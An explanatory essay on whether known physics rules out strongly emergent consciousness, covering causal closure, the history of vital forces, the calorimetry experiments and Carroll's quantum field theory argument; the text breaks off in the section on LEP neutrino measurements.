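# Does known physics rule out strongly emergent consciousness?

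## What the argument says and which kind of emergence it targets

A property or behavior of a whole is emergent when none of the parts has it alone. For example, a single water molecule is not wet, and no single nerve cell remembers a telephone number. Most scientists think the parts and the laws they obey still determine everything the whole does in such cases. Some philosophers make an exception for consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to see red or be in pain. They hold that a sufficiently complex brain, or perhaps a machine, gains powers that the laws governing its particles don't determine.

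The main empirical objection to strongly emergent consciousness is that physicists already know the laws governing the matter in brains, and that those laws leave no room for further powers. But "emergence" has two different meanings, and philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen versions of the claim that physics leaves no room. Some versions are too weak to threaten strong emergence, and at least one assumes its conclusion.

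### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if the parts and their laws determine it but it needs its own description. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. Some groups of cells form "gliders", patterns that move across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but anyone who applies them step by step will see it happen. The philosopher David Chalmers uses such patterns in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) to show that a result can be unexpected and still deducible. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists almost always mean this weak kind when they speak of emergence.

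Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a whole can have causal powers that the laws governing its parts do not fix. No amount of calculation from the parts would reveal those powers.

Chalmers defines strong emergence differently, in a way that affects what physics can rule out. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. The British philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar point in 1925 with an imaginary "mathematical archangel", a being with unlimited powers of calculation and microscopic sight. According to Closer To Truth, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell.

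Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. Broad's archangel, for example, might be unable to deduce what ammonia smells like and still predict every movement of the ammonia, the nose and the brain. If consciousness is only an emergent quality, every particle still follows the laws of physics, whereas emergent behaviour would mean that some particles do not. Chalmers believes that consciousness is an emergent quality and leaves open whether there is emergent behaviour as well. The argument from physics targets emergent behaviour, which is strong emergence in the sense of new causal powers.

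### The completeness of physics

The argument's central premise is the completeness of physics, also called causal closure, which says that every physical event that has a cause has physical causes sufficient to determine it or its chances. This wording follows David Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), which adds that the physical causes do this according to physical laws. Papineau claims that nobody ever has to look outside physics for the causes of physical events. Few subjects are complete in this way. Psychologists, for example, must sometimes look outside psychology for the causes of mental events, since sitting on a drawing pin causes pain.

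Why insist on causes that suffice? Suppose the principle required only that every physical event have some physical cause. A person reaches for a glass, and the movement has two causes, the firing of certain nerve cells and a non-physical decision, neither of which would have been enough alone. The movement has a physical cause, so it satisfies the principle, and the non-physical decision has still changed what the arm did. Barbara Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, rejects the weak wording for this reason. (It is also too strong in one respect, since the Big Bang may have had no cause at all.)

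The other extreme is to say that physical events have only physical causes. This version does exclude the non-physical decision, but only by stipulation. The opponents here are interactionists, who think that non-physical minds or mental properties change what happens in the physical world. Since they already accept that mental events cause physical ones, the claim that only physical events can do so immediately implies that those mental events are physical. E. J. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (2000), points out that an interactionist can fairly call this question-begging.

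Sufficiency lies between the two extremes, but Lowe argues that it does not rule out non-physical causes by itself. Suppose that events in the brain cause a non-physical decision, which then helps to move the arm. The brain events suffice for the movement because they bring about everything else it needs, including the decision, but the movement still could not have happened without the decision. In the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version of the principle, a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. Lowe strengthens this version to require a sufficient physical cause at each such time, and finds that a non-physical mind could still have physical effects if a brain event can cause a decision at the same instant.

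Papineau's later wording closes this gap. In his encyclopedia entry *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005), he requires a "sufficient immediate physical cause", where "immediate" means that the cause does not work through a non-physical intermediary. His earlier phrase "according to physical laws" has much the same effect, since a causal route through a non-physical decision depends on laws linking brains to minds.

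Lowe also questions the evidence for completeness. Even if researchers showed that something in the brain 100 milliseconds before a movement was sufficient for it, they would not have shown that a purely physical state was sufficient 90 milliseconds before, when a non-physical decision might be contributing. This is a fair objection to inferring completeness from observed links between brain activity and behaviour. It has less force against an argument that starts from the laws of particles, because those laws, if they hold in brains, connect the physical state at each moment to the next.

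The clause about chances is needed because in quantum physics no cause determines some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Papineau argues that the clause also rules out a mind that acts by choosing among the possible outcomes without breaking any law. Such a mind would presumably have to change the probabilities of those outcomes, which physical causes have already fixed according to the chance version of completeness.

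The word "physical" also needs a definition. If it means the physics in today's textbooks, completeness is probably false, since physicists expect to discover more. If it means some ideal future physics, nobody knows what the claim amounts to. This dilemma goes back to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Papineau responds by defining "physical" as whatever is neither essentially mental nor biological, and bets that future additions to physics will not be mental. Montero agrees that the dispute is about whether anything fundamentally mental exists, and concludes that the success of physics is not in itself evidence for completeness. If fundamental mental properties existed, physicists could study them too, and a finished, successful physics could include minds among its basic ingredients.

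### The argument in steps

With completeness in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experience affects behaviour. Thirst, for example, makes a person reach for a glass.
2. The physics of brains is complete: physical causes suffice to fix what happens in them, or to fix its chances.
3. The effects of experience are not routinely caused twice over, once by physical causes and once by something else.
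4. So experience is not an extra power acting in addition to the physical causes.

The premise about double causes needs some defence, because double causes do occur. Papineau's example is a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either alone would have killed him. But nobody wants to say that an arm would have risen even if its owner had not decided to raise it. And if every deliberate movement had two independent causes, something would have to make them occur together, and Papineau sees no plausible mechanism for that. A few philosophers accept systematic double causation anyway. Lowe thinks accepting it looks suspiciously ad hoc, even though he defends interactionism.

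The conclusion allows thirst to have effects. Papineau infers that, unlike the bullet and the lightning, the thirst and the brain activity are not independent causes. The thirst may be a physical state, or it may be a state that some physical arrangement realises, so that anything with the same physical make-up in the same surroundings must also have it. The argument is compatible with weak emergence.

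Someone who finds this unacceptable can deny that experience affects behaviour. This view, epiphenomenalism, holds that the brain causes experience but experience has no physical effects. It is hard to accept, because it implies that conscious thirst never causes anyone to get a drink. But it is consistent with completeness, and Montero notes that the argument applies only to mental events that do have physical effects.

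### Fields, quantum states and chances

Quantum laws govern the particles in a brain, and modern physics describes those particles as excitations of fields. A field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space and time, such as the temperature of the air in a room. Physicists treat some fields, such as the electromagnetic field, as basic. An electron is something like a ripple in an electron field.

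A quantum state, or wave function, is the full quantum description of a system. It assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome of a measurement. Amplitudes have a direction as well as a size, so they can reinforce or cancel one another.

While nothing disturbs the system, its state changes by unitary evolution, a deterministic process that the Schrödinger equation describes. Given the state now, the equation yields exactly one state for any later time. Chance enters when someone makes a measurement. The Born rule gives the probability of each outcome as the squared size of its amplitude:

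p = |ψ|²

If the amplitudes for finding an ion (an electrically charged atom) inside and outside a nerve cell have sizes 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities are their squares, 0.36 and 0.64. Sean Carroll writes in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) that there is no hidden structure beneath these numbers, and that the outcome is truly random once the amplitudes are given.

Collapse is the change, when a quantum system is measured, from a state with several possible outcomes to one with a single definite outcome. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and some deny that collapse ever happens.

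### The forecast test

Imagine a perfect calculator, a version of Broad's archangel, who knows only the laws of particles. Someone is about to reach for a glass of water, and the calculator receives the complete quantum state of that person and their surroundings. It picks one sodium ion beside a nerve cell in the person's brain and calculates the probability of finding the ion in each possible place a tenth of a second later. The laws it uses concern fields, masses and charges, not thirst, and they are the same for an ion in a brain as for an ion in a rock.

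If consciousness is strongly emergent and its new powers affect this movement, the forecast for at least one such ion, or the probabilities it gives, will be wrong. Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola say in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) that a believer in strongly emergent consciousness must likewise think that quantum field theory gives incorrect predictions for electrons in a brain. In his earlier paper, Carroll writes that one can accept what the theory predicts for a brain or modify the theory, and that "there is no third alternative".

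No laboratory could carry out this test. A brain contains roughly 10²⁷ particles, and checking a probability takes many runs from the same starting state, but a living brain never returns to the same state. The test is still useful because it turns a dispute about the nature of mind into one about the behaviour of matter, where indirect evidence can be relevant.

The calculator must use only laws that apply to a particle regardless of the larger arrangement it belongs to. Otherwise, as Chalmers observes, a defender of completeness could always respond to emergent behaviour by writing a new and very complicated basic law for brain-like arrangements. Physics would then be complete again, even though the emergentist had been right.

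The forecast could fail in several ways. For example, a special force might act only in living or conscious things, pushing the ion in addition to the forces found everywhere. Papineau recounts that Newton's followers accepted vital and mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. Completeness excludes such forces, provided we count them as mental or biological rather than as late additions to physics.

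A new law might instead change how the familiar forces work in certain arrangements of matter. Carroll and Parola write down the form it could take. Simplified, the next state of a particle is a sum of three terms:

next state = own motion + ordinary interactions + σ × new influence

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system. It is zero when a few particles collide in an accelerator but could become non-zero when atoms form a brain. Carroll and Parola think everything physicists know about quantum fields counts against this, but they call it a logical possibility. In one version, the new influence depends on additional variables that the particles do not determine. If those variables are mental, completeness excludes this version. In the other, the influence depends only on how the particles are arranged. Physical causes then still suffice for every physical event, so completeness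 is true, even though the calculator, who lacks the new law, wrongly predicts the ion's behavior. Excluding the second version requires a stronger premise, that the laws physicists have found in small systems also hold in brains.

Mental features could also change the probabilities of quantum outcomes while leaving unitary evolution as it is. Carroll sketches a modified Born rule, p = f(ψ, M), where M is some mental feature of the situation. Such a rule could alter the rate of chemical reactions in a brain without affecting experiments on unconscious equipment. The version of completeness that covers chances excludes this rule, but a version that covered only determined events would allow it.

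If experience has no effects, the forecast for the ion is always correct, so neither the completeness of physics nor any measurement of the ion can rule out this possibility. An argument against it has to rely on the premise that experience affects behaviour.

### The positions

Papineau defends completeness on historical grounds, noting that physiologists have studied nerves and cells in ever finer detail and found no special forces. Carroll defends it from quantum field theory, arguing that the known laws already cover everything that happens in a brain. Emergentists answer that laws established on a few particles at a time may not be the only ones that operate in a complex whole. Epiphenomenalists accept what physics predicts about the brain and deny that experience has physical effects. Russellian monists accept the same predictions but hold that physics describes only what matter does,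 and that its intrinsic nature is experience or something underlying it. Others propose that consciousness causes quantum collapse during measurement. Still others, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, propose that the mind influences quantum events inside nerve cells.

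## The historical case: the search for special forces came up empty

Philosophers have argued for materialism since antiquity, but physicalism, the view that anything with physical effects must itself be physical, became dominant only in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau argues that it came so late because, for most of the modern period, scientists did not believe that physics was complete and had no good reason to. The argument from completeness is simple enough that someone could have given it at almost any time, but it needed that premise. Papineau credits the change to new evidence, "not any tide of philosophical fashion".

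The evidence comes from a long search for special forces that would act only in living or conscious things. For about two centuries, scientists were ready to believe in such forces.

### Mind and motion from Descartes to Newton

René Descartes held that a non-physical mind acts on the body through the pineal gland, a small structure near the centre of the brain. He also held that the quantity of motion, which is mass times speed, stays constant whenever pieces of matter interact. Speed has no direction, so a car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour keeps the same quantity of motion. A mind could therefore change the direction of a particle in the pineal gland without breaking Descartes's law. Papineau describes this as a gap in the physics that Descartes filled with the mind.

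Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz pointed out the gap and closed it. He replaced Descartes's law with two others, which physicists still use for collisions between perfectly elastic bodies. One concerns momentum, which is mass times velocity and so has a direction. The other concerns kinetic energy, the energy of motion. For two bodies that meet head-on, the laws are:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = constant

½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂² = constant

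Suppose a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest. Two equations relate the two unknown velocities after the collision. Apart from the starting velocities, only one pair satisfies both equations: 1 metre per second for the heavy ball and 4 for the light one. (In a glancing collision the angle of contact also matters, but that is physical too.) Leibniz and his contemporaries thought that bodies affect one another only by colliding. If so, the earlier motions of particles determine all the later ones, and a mind cannot change them.

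Leibniz had a version of completeness in the seventeenth century, but he did not conclude that the mind is physical. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, he had no doubt that mind and brain are separate, and so inferred that the mind never affects the body. He held that God had arranged in advance for the two to correspond, a doctrine he called pre-established harmony.

Isaac Newton's physics replaced this picture at the end of the century and again allowed for mental causes. Newton accepted that forces such as gravity can accelerate a body without contact. His second law, force equals mass times acceleration, determines how a body moves under given forces but doesn't specify which forces exist. His followers added magnetic, chemical and cohesive forces to gravity, and vital and mental forces as well. Papineau adds in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Naturalism*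 (2007), that nothing in the original Newtonian principles stopped a mental force from arising spontaneously. This fit the ordinary idea of a free decision, and interactionism remained compatible with physics for more than a century.

### Energy conservation

Newtonian forces also spoiled Leibniz's law of kinetic energy. Two planets moving apart slow down as gravity pulls them back, so their kinetic energy falls even though they have hit nothing. Physicists eventually repaired the law by adding potential energy, the energy that bodies have because of their positions in a field of force. As the planets separate, their potential energy rises by exactly the amount of kinetic energy they lose. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had concluded that every force works this way:

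kinetic energy + potential energy = constant

Hermann von Helmholtz was a young army surgeon when he gave the principle its mathematical form. A biographical entry, *Helmholtz Hermann von*, records that most of his minor papers between 1843 and 1847 dealt with animal heat and muscle contraction, and that he read his memoir on the conservation of force to the Physical Society in Berlin on 23 July 1847. Bowler and Morus (2020) note that Helmholtz named the dream of perpetual motion as one of the things that led to the principle. If a vital force could appear in a muscle, lift a weight and vanish without using anything up, an animal would be a perpetual motion machine.

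The philosopher Lydia Patton writes that Helmholtz saw his results as in direct conflict with vital forces. Papineau thinks conservation of energy doesn't rule such forces out. A mental force could satisfy the law if it had its own potential energy, which rose when the force slowed particles down and fell when it sped them up. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in such a store of energy, and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from their theory.

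Conservation of energy did seem to exclude spontaneity. If a particle's potential energy depends only on how things are arranged, the arrangement also determines the force on the particle at each point. If a mind could change the potential energy at will, the total energy would change each time it did so. Defenders of mental forces therefore had to suppose that these forces obeyed strict laws, which troubled many Victorians who wanted to keep free will.

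The behaviour of Helmholtz's contemporaries suggests that Papineau is right about how much the law of conservation of energy left open. Ewald Hering, Helmholtz's rival in the physiology of perception, continued to explain perception by an "organic memory" supported by vital forces throughout the body. According to Merz's (1906) history of nineteenth-century thought, Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, held that conservation does not apply to mental processes, which instead follow a principle of growing mental energy. Wundt's view fits poorly with Papineau's sequence, in which the law first constrains mental forces and physiology then eliminates them.

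### Dogs and people in calorimeters

In the 1840s, the claim that living bodies conserve energy was still largely a research programme. The historian Elizabeth Neswald, in *An American Physiologist Abroad*, credits the proof to Max Rubner, a German physiologist who began this work in the 1880s. He eventually built a calorimeter, a device for measuring heat, large enough to hold a dog.

The dog spent 24 hours in a closed chamber while the calorimeter recorded the heat it gave off. Rubner used a respiration apparatus connected to the chamber to work out what the dog's body had burned in that time. From this he calculated how much heat the dog should have produced, and he compared that figure with the recorded heat. *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition* describes the outcome as "a triumphant demonstration" of energy conservation.

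People were harder to measure. At Wesleyan University in Connecticut, W. O. Atwater and the physicist E. B. Rosa built a calorimeter that a person could live in, an airtight copper chamber inside walls of zinc and wood, with air spaces between them. Atwater later improved it with F. G. Benedict. Sherman writes in *Calorimeter Experiments* that no one had obtained complete and satisfactory data over periods of one to several days before this apparatus existed. Its development had taken twelve years by the time of Atwater and Benedict's *A Respiration Calorimeter with Appliances for the Direct Determination of Oxygen* (1905).

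The builders first checked the chamber with heat sources they understood. Atwater and Rosa, in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*, describe passing a measured electric current through a known resistance, which generates a calculable amount of heat. They then burned alcohol inside, a more realistic test because burning alcohol, like a living person, uses oxygen and gives off water vapour.

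With a person inside, the calculation was less direct, because nobody could see what the body was burning. *The Atwater Rosa Respiration Calorimeter* sets out the method:

1. Nitrogen in the urine and faeces showed how much protein the body had broken down, and so how much of the carbon it gave off came from protein.
2. The experimenters subtracted this from all the carbon in the breath, urine and faeces. The remainder came from carbohydrate and fat.
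3. They assumed that the person had burned all the carbohydrate they had eaten, and put the rest down to fat.

They could then add up the energy from the three sources and compare the total with the heat in the calorimeter. Atwater and Benedict reported daily averages from forty days of experiments on three people. A contemporary handbook, *A text-book of physiological chemistry*, describes "an almost absolutely complete agreement" between the measured and calculated figures from Atwater's group.

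These experiments are good evidence that living bodies conserve energy but poor evidence about special forces, partly because the amounts of energy they measure are so large. A resting adult gives off about 2,000 kilocalories a day. Even if the measured energy input and output agreed to one part in a thousand, they could still differ by 2 kilocalories, or about 8,400 joules, which is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person twelve metres. A mind that only made a few nerve cells fire would need a tiny fraction of that.

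A more basic problem is that the test, however precise, would miss a mental force with its own potential energy if the force stored the same amount of energy at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. Rubner and Atwater could have detected a force that created large amounts of energy, but not "nervous energy".

### The two inductive arguments

Papineau accepts this limit. The philosopher Sophie Gibb recounts in *Physical Determinability* that he first thought completeness would follow from the conservation laws, then realised that these laws don't specify what kinds of energy there are. He needed separate reasons to think that there is no mental energy, and *The Rise of Physicalism* offers two.

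Papineau calls one argument the argument from fundamental forces. Scientists once thought friction, cohesion and chemical attraction were separate forces. Each turned out to result from a few more basic forces, above all the electrical forces between charged particles. Papineau infers that other apparently special forces will also reduce to "a small stock of basic physical forces". If a mental force did move an arm, it would probably turn out to be electromagnetism in a complicated setting.

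Robert Garcia, in *Closing in on Causal Closure* (2014), objects that philosophers still dispute how far such reductions have succeeded, and that assuming mental forces are not basic begs the question. He says that mental events look different from physical ones, so there is some reason to expect mental forces to be an exception.

The charge of begging the question is too strong. Every induction extends a pattern to an unexamined case, so someone who thinks the new case is special can always make this charge. The strength of the induction depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. We learn little about minds from friction between two bricks. Vital forces are a much better comparison, because their defenders also thought that matter moves differently when it is part of the right kind of whole.

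Mental forces are comparable to vital forces because they are supposed to move matter, just as vital forces were. Some philosophers reject any comparison between life and consciousness. They argue that vitalists doubted physics could explain what organisms do, whereas the puzzle about consciousness is why there is anything it is like to be an organism. This is a fair objection when the comparison is with emergent qualities, but not when it is with mental forces.

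The other argument, from physiology, is more direct. Papineau reasons that if special forces operated inside bodies, there would be some sign of them. Physiologists have examined bodies in great detail and found only familiar physical forces, so there are probably no others. *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* (Montero and Papineau, 2005) mentions neurophysiology and the discovery of DNA among the relevant developments. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane could account for the shape and speed of the nerve impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre.

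Physiologists cannot yet explain every bodily movement, and some critics have taken this argument to require that they can. Montero and Papineau reply that it relies only on the fact that physiologists have so far found no irreducibly mental causes.

Garcia has a better objection. Physicists know very little about deep space, but their laws are so well established that they can apply them there with confidence. Neuroscientists also know rather little about the brain, and Garcia doubts that they have equally well-established principles to apply to its unexplored parts. His contrast suggests a possible reply, which is to apply the laws of physics themselves to the brain. But that argument is different from Papineau's and needs its own evidence.

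Papineau thinks the two arguments together are decisive, and concludes that completeness has been "fully established by over a century of empirical research". Gibb disagrees. She argues that even if no mental energy exists, completeness follows only if the only way a non-physical event could make a difference is by changing the amount or distribution of energy or momentum, and if nothing could redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. An interactionist can deny either assumption.

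*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises a different difficulty. The induction is supposed to run from the physical causes that scientists have found to the claim that all physical events have physical causes. But some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, think that fundamental physics contains no causes, only equations that link the state of the world at one time to its state at another. Papineau can concede this. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he notes that completeness can be stated without the word "cause", as the claim that earlier physical events and physical laws determine the chances of later physical events.

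### Did physicalism follow the evidence?

If Papineau is right that evidence drove philosophers to physicalism, their arguments for it should have appeared soon after the evidence did. He dates the decisive evidence to the middle of the twentieth century, when scientists came to understand the electrochemical workings of nerve cells in detail. The best-known arguments for physicalism came soon afterwards. Herbert Feigl published his in 1958, as did Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, followed by J. J. C. Smart in 1959, David Lewis in 1966, David Armstrong in 1968 and Donald Davidson in 1970.

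The timing fits well, and it also fits the limits of calorimetry. If energy conservation had been enough to establish completeness, we would expect the surge around 1900, when Atwater's results were new.

The arguments themselves fit Papineau's account less neatly. He says that Feigl, Oppenheim and Putnam appealed openly to completeness, but that in other cases, such as Smart's, it "lay below the surface". Smart complained that mental states distinct from brain states would be "nomological danglers", attached to the rest of nature by laws that explain nothing about behaviour. Papineau is right that this complaint depends on completeness, because a mental state that moved the arm would not be a dangler. But an unstated premise is weak evidence of what changed Smart's mind, and none of this shows that these philosophers had been reading physiology.

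Philosophy was also changing for its own reasons. The logical positivists, who were influential between the wars, rejected vitalism because nobody had confirmed any vital laws. They cared about whether all the sciences should share a method, and paid little attention to whether everything is made of the same physical stuff. The rise of physicalism may therefore be partly a revival of interest in the second question. Materialists also did not always wait for evidence. A fierce public dispute over materialism began in the German-speaking countries in the 1840s, a century before anyone understood nerve cells in this detail.

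Not every abandoned vital force is a case of scientists looking for an extra force acting on matter and failing to find it. Albrecht von Haller and other eighteenth-century physiologists used "life" much as Newton had used gravity, as an unknown that linked observable processes such as digestion and sensation, and they made no claim about what it was. Experiments can refute a force that moves particles, but scientists drop a placeholder like this when someone finds a better explanation.

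A blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), praises Papineau's paper but calls its history quick and at times openly speculative, and asks whether historians support it. One reader who had been researching vitalism replied that Papineau was right about the importance of energy conservation. According to this reader, nineteenth-century scientists first treated vital force as another form of energy, convertible into heat and motion, and only later decided that there was no separate vital form. In *The Completeness of Physics* (1999), David Spurrett also judges that the record since the nineteenth century has strengthened the case for a small number of purely physical forces and weakened the case for emergentism.

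The broad outline is probably right, but it is hard to establish from dates alone that evidence rather than fashion persuaded philosophers. Completeness doesn't depend on this, since philosophers could have come to believe a true and well-supported claim for bad reasons.

### What a failed search is worth

Failing to find something is evidence against it only to the extent that the search would have found it if it existed. Montero and Papineau give the example of someone who has never seen a bat in the cellar but has only gone there during the day. They also consider a man who dropped his keys in a dark alley but looks for them under the street light because he can see there. Physiologists might likewise have looked for special forces where it was easiest to look rather than where such forces would operate.

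A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *d* be the probability that past research would have detected a special force if there were one. Then the failure to detect any changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone begins with even odds that the force exists. If *d* is 0.95, the odds fall to 1 to 20, and the probability drops from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If *d* is 0.1, a century of research lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent.

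Papineau's argument from the reduction of so many other forces is a reason to start this calculation with low odds. His argument from physiology is a reason to lower them further, by an amount that depends entirely on *d*.

Montero and Papineau respond to the street-light worry by noting that no other method of investigation has found irreducibly mental causes either. This helps only if some of those methods could have found them, since adding searches that were unlikely to succeed does little to raise *d*. Montero and Papineau aim to defend the argument against an objection about the meaning of "physical", and they acknowledge that vindicating the induction itself would be "a substantial empirical task".

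Hardly any physiologists set out to look for mental forces, but their ordinary measurements could have revealed them. Anyone who compares the currents across a nerve cell's membrane with a prediction will notice a large discrepancy, whatever its source, and would have good reason to publish it. Papineau remarks in *Philosophical Naturalism* that if minds filled gaps in physics, physicists would not need expensive accelerators to produce anomalies, because they could find plenty inside people's heads.

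The joke is fair if the force routinely gives nerve cells a noticeable push, because *d* is then high and the historical case against the force is strong. But nobody has measured a living brain with anything close to the precision of a particle accelerator, and physiologists have done much of their most exact work on isolated cells and fibres, such as the squid's. A force that acted only in a whole, conscious brain would not appear in those preparations. If it were also weak, it could easily be mistaken for noise in a living animal. The failed searches are weak evidence against a force like that, so the case for completeness has to rest on the laws that govern the particles.

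## The case from quantum field theory: the laws behind everyday life are known

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the lack of precise measurements on living brains matters less than it seems. He says physicists already know the laws of particles and forces that underlie everyday life, and have good reason to trust those laws even where nobody has tested them.

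The argument uses two terms from modern physics. An effective field theory is a quantum theory of fields that physicists expect to be accurate only below a stated energy, the cutoff. The Core Theory is an effective field theory that combines the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers every known particle and every force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity for places where gravity is weak. Carroll's argument has six steps:

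1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it fits all the experimental data so far from everyday conditions.
3. There are only two ways to change it within this framework: alter how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
4. Altering the known fields enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments limit such changes too.
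5. Experiments also imply that any new fields are too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to think that physicists know the laws underlying everyday life completely.

### How physicists know where the theory applies

When Newton published his law of gravity, nobody could tell from the equation where it would fail. It might have broken down for very strong gravity, very weak gravity or very fast objects. Astronomers later found that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's prediction, and Einstein's theory accounted for the difference.

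Effective field theories are different because their errors depend on energy in a known way. In quantum physics, ripples with short wavelengths have high energies. Physicists don't know what happens at the highest energies, where there may be undiscovered heavy particles or space may be grainy. In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson showed how to make predictions without this knowledge. He chose a cutoff energy, written Λ, and absorbed the effects of everything above it into the numbers that describe the ripples below it. Low-energy predictions are then the same for any cutoff well above the energies of interest.

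Carroll illustrates this with a single field, φ. Its potential energy at each point is a sum that goes on forever:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here *m* is the mass of the field's particles and the *c*'s are numbers without units. In the units physicists use, φ is an energy and every term must be an energy to the fourth power, so they divide any term with more than four φ's by a power of the cutoff, Λ. In a process with energy *E*, φ is roughly as large as *E*, so the φ⁶ term is about (*E*/Λ)² times the size of the φ⁴ term. Chemical reactions involve about 10 electron volts (eV) or less, where one electron volt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt. At 10 eV, with a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, the φ⁶ term is about 10²⁰ times smaller than the φ⁴ term.

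An effective field theory therefore has infinitely many terms, but only a few matter at low energies. The Core Theory already includes every such term its symmetries allow, which is why Carroll thinks the theory is so hard to adjust.

The small terms do not vanish, however. At low energies the weak nuclear force amounts to one of them, and it is noticeable because it makes some atomic nuclei decay, which the larger terms cannot do. But a small term that pushed on ions in a nerve cell would have to compete with electric forces.

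The calculation also assumes that the *c*'s are not enormous. Carroll calls this a "natural" expectation and says it holds in cases where physicists know the deeper theory and can calculate the numbers. Its record elsewhere is mixed. For example, the measured energy of empty space is far smaller than the same reasoning suggests. That failure doesn't support the case for new forces in the brain, which would require a number about 10²⁰ times larger than expected.

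### The Core Theory equation

Carroll writes the whole theory as one equation. In slightly simplified notation it is:

amplitude = ∫ [Dg][DA][Dψ][DΦ] exp{ i ∫ d⁴x √−g [ R/16πG − ¼F² + iψ̄γDψ + |DΦ|² − V(Φ) + (ψ̄YΦψ + h.c.) + ΣO(Λ) ] }, with k < Λ

It gives the amplitude for the fields to go from one arrangement to another, and the Born rule turns this amplitude into a probability. The terms in the large square brackets describe the fields:

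- R/16πG is gravity, expressed as the curvature of space and time.
- −¼F² covers the fields of the electromagnetic, strong and weak forces.
- iψ̄γDψ covers the motion of matter particles, such as electrons and quarks, and the way the forces push on them.
- |DΦ|² − V(Φ) is the Higgs field, which fills all of space.
- ψ̄YΦψ is the interaction through which the Higgs field gives matter particles their masses. (The letters h.c. stand for a companion term that keeps the total probability equal to one.)
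- ΣO(Λ) is the endless series of terms that the cutoff makes small.

The integral over *x* adds up the bracketed terms across space and time, with √−g allowing for curvature. The outer integral adds the contributions of every way the fields could get from the first arrangement to the second. The condition k < Λ leaves out ripples with energies above the cutoff.

Each term combines fields and their rates of change at a single point. This is locality, the rule that a field at a point is directly influenced only by fields at that point.

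Most terms in the equation make no difference to a nerve cell. Carroll notes that, apart from gravity and nuclear processes, charged particles and the electromagnetic field account for all the physics relevant to human biology. The perfect calculator in the forecast test could therefore use a much shorter equation.

### Brains are far below the tested energies

Carroll puts the cutoff at 10¹¹ eV because experimenters have thoroughly explored particle collisions up to that energy. The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at about 10¹³ eV, but the quarks and other particles inside the protons share this energy, so each collision between those particles has much less.

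Everyday energies are tiny by comparison. Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. A sodium ion gains or loses about 0.07 eV when it crosses the membrane of a nerve cell, which has a voltage of about 0.07 volts. Large objects carry more energy in total, but the energy per particle is what matters, and a proton in a speeding bullet has only about 0.01 eV.

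Carroll generously extends the everyday range to 10⁹ eV, which includes the nuclear reactions that power the Sun and is still only a hundredth of the cutoff. Processes in living things stay below 100 eV, so he calculates that the theory would fail there only if physicists had overestimated its range by a factor of more than a billion.

Gravity must also be weak, meaning that GM/rc² is much less than one. At the Earth's surface, the planet's gravity gives a value of less than one part in a billion. Brains easily meet both the energy and gravity conditions. These conditions are enough only if the theory's limits depend on energy and gravity, and not on, say, the number or arrangement of particles.

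### Why a relevant new particle should have turned up

Carroll considers the possibility that an undiscovered particle, X, influences how nerve cells in the brain behave. To affect anything, X must interact with electrons or quarks, presumably by exchanging another particle, Y.

An electron and an X can exchange a Y and move apart. An electron can also annihilate with its antiparticle, a positron, to produce a Y, which then decays into an X and an anti-X. Physicists draw both processes with the same diagram, rotated by ninety degrees, and can calculate the amplitude for one from the amplitude for the other. In quantum field theory, this relation is called crossing symmetry. It implies that a particle that can push on electrons can also be produced in a collision between an electron and a positron, provided the collision has enough energy.

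Physicists produced millions of such collisions at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) between 1989 and 2000. Many produced a Z boson, a heavy carrier of the weak force that decays almost at once. Some Z bosons decay into neutrinos, which leave the detectors unseen. Any further kind of invisible particle would give the Z another way to decay and shorten its life, which would spread the measured energies over a wider range. Physicists express the result as a number of neutrino types. Three are known, and Carroll quotes a measured value of 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

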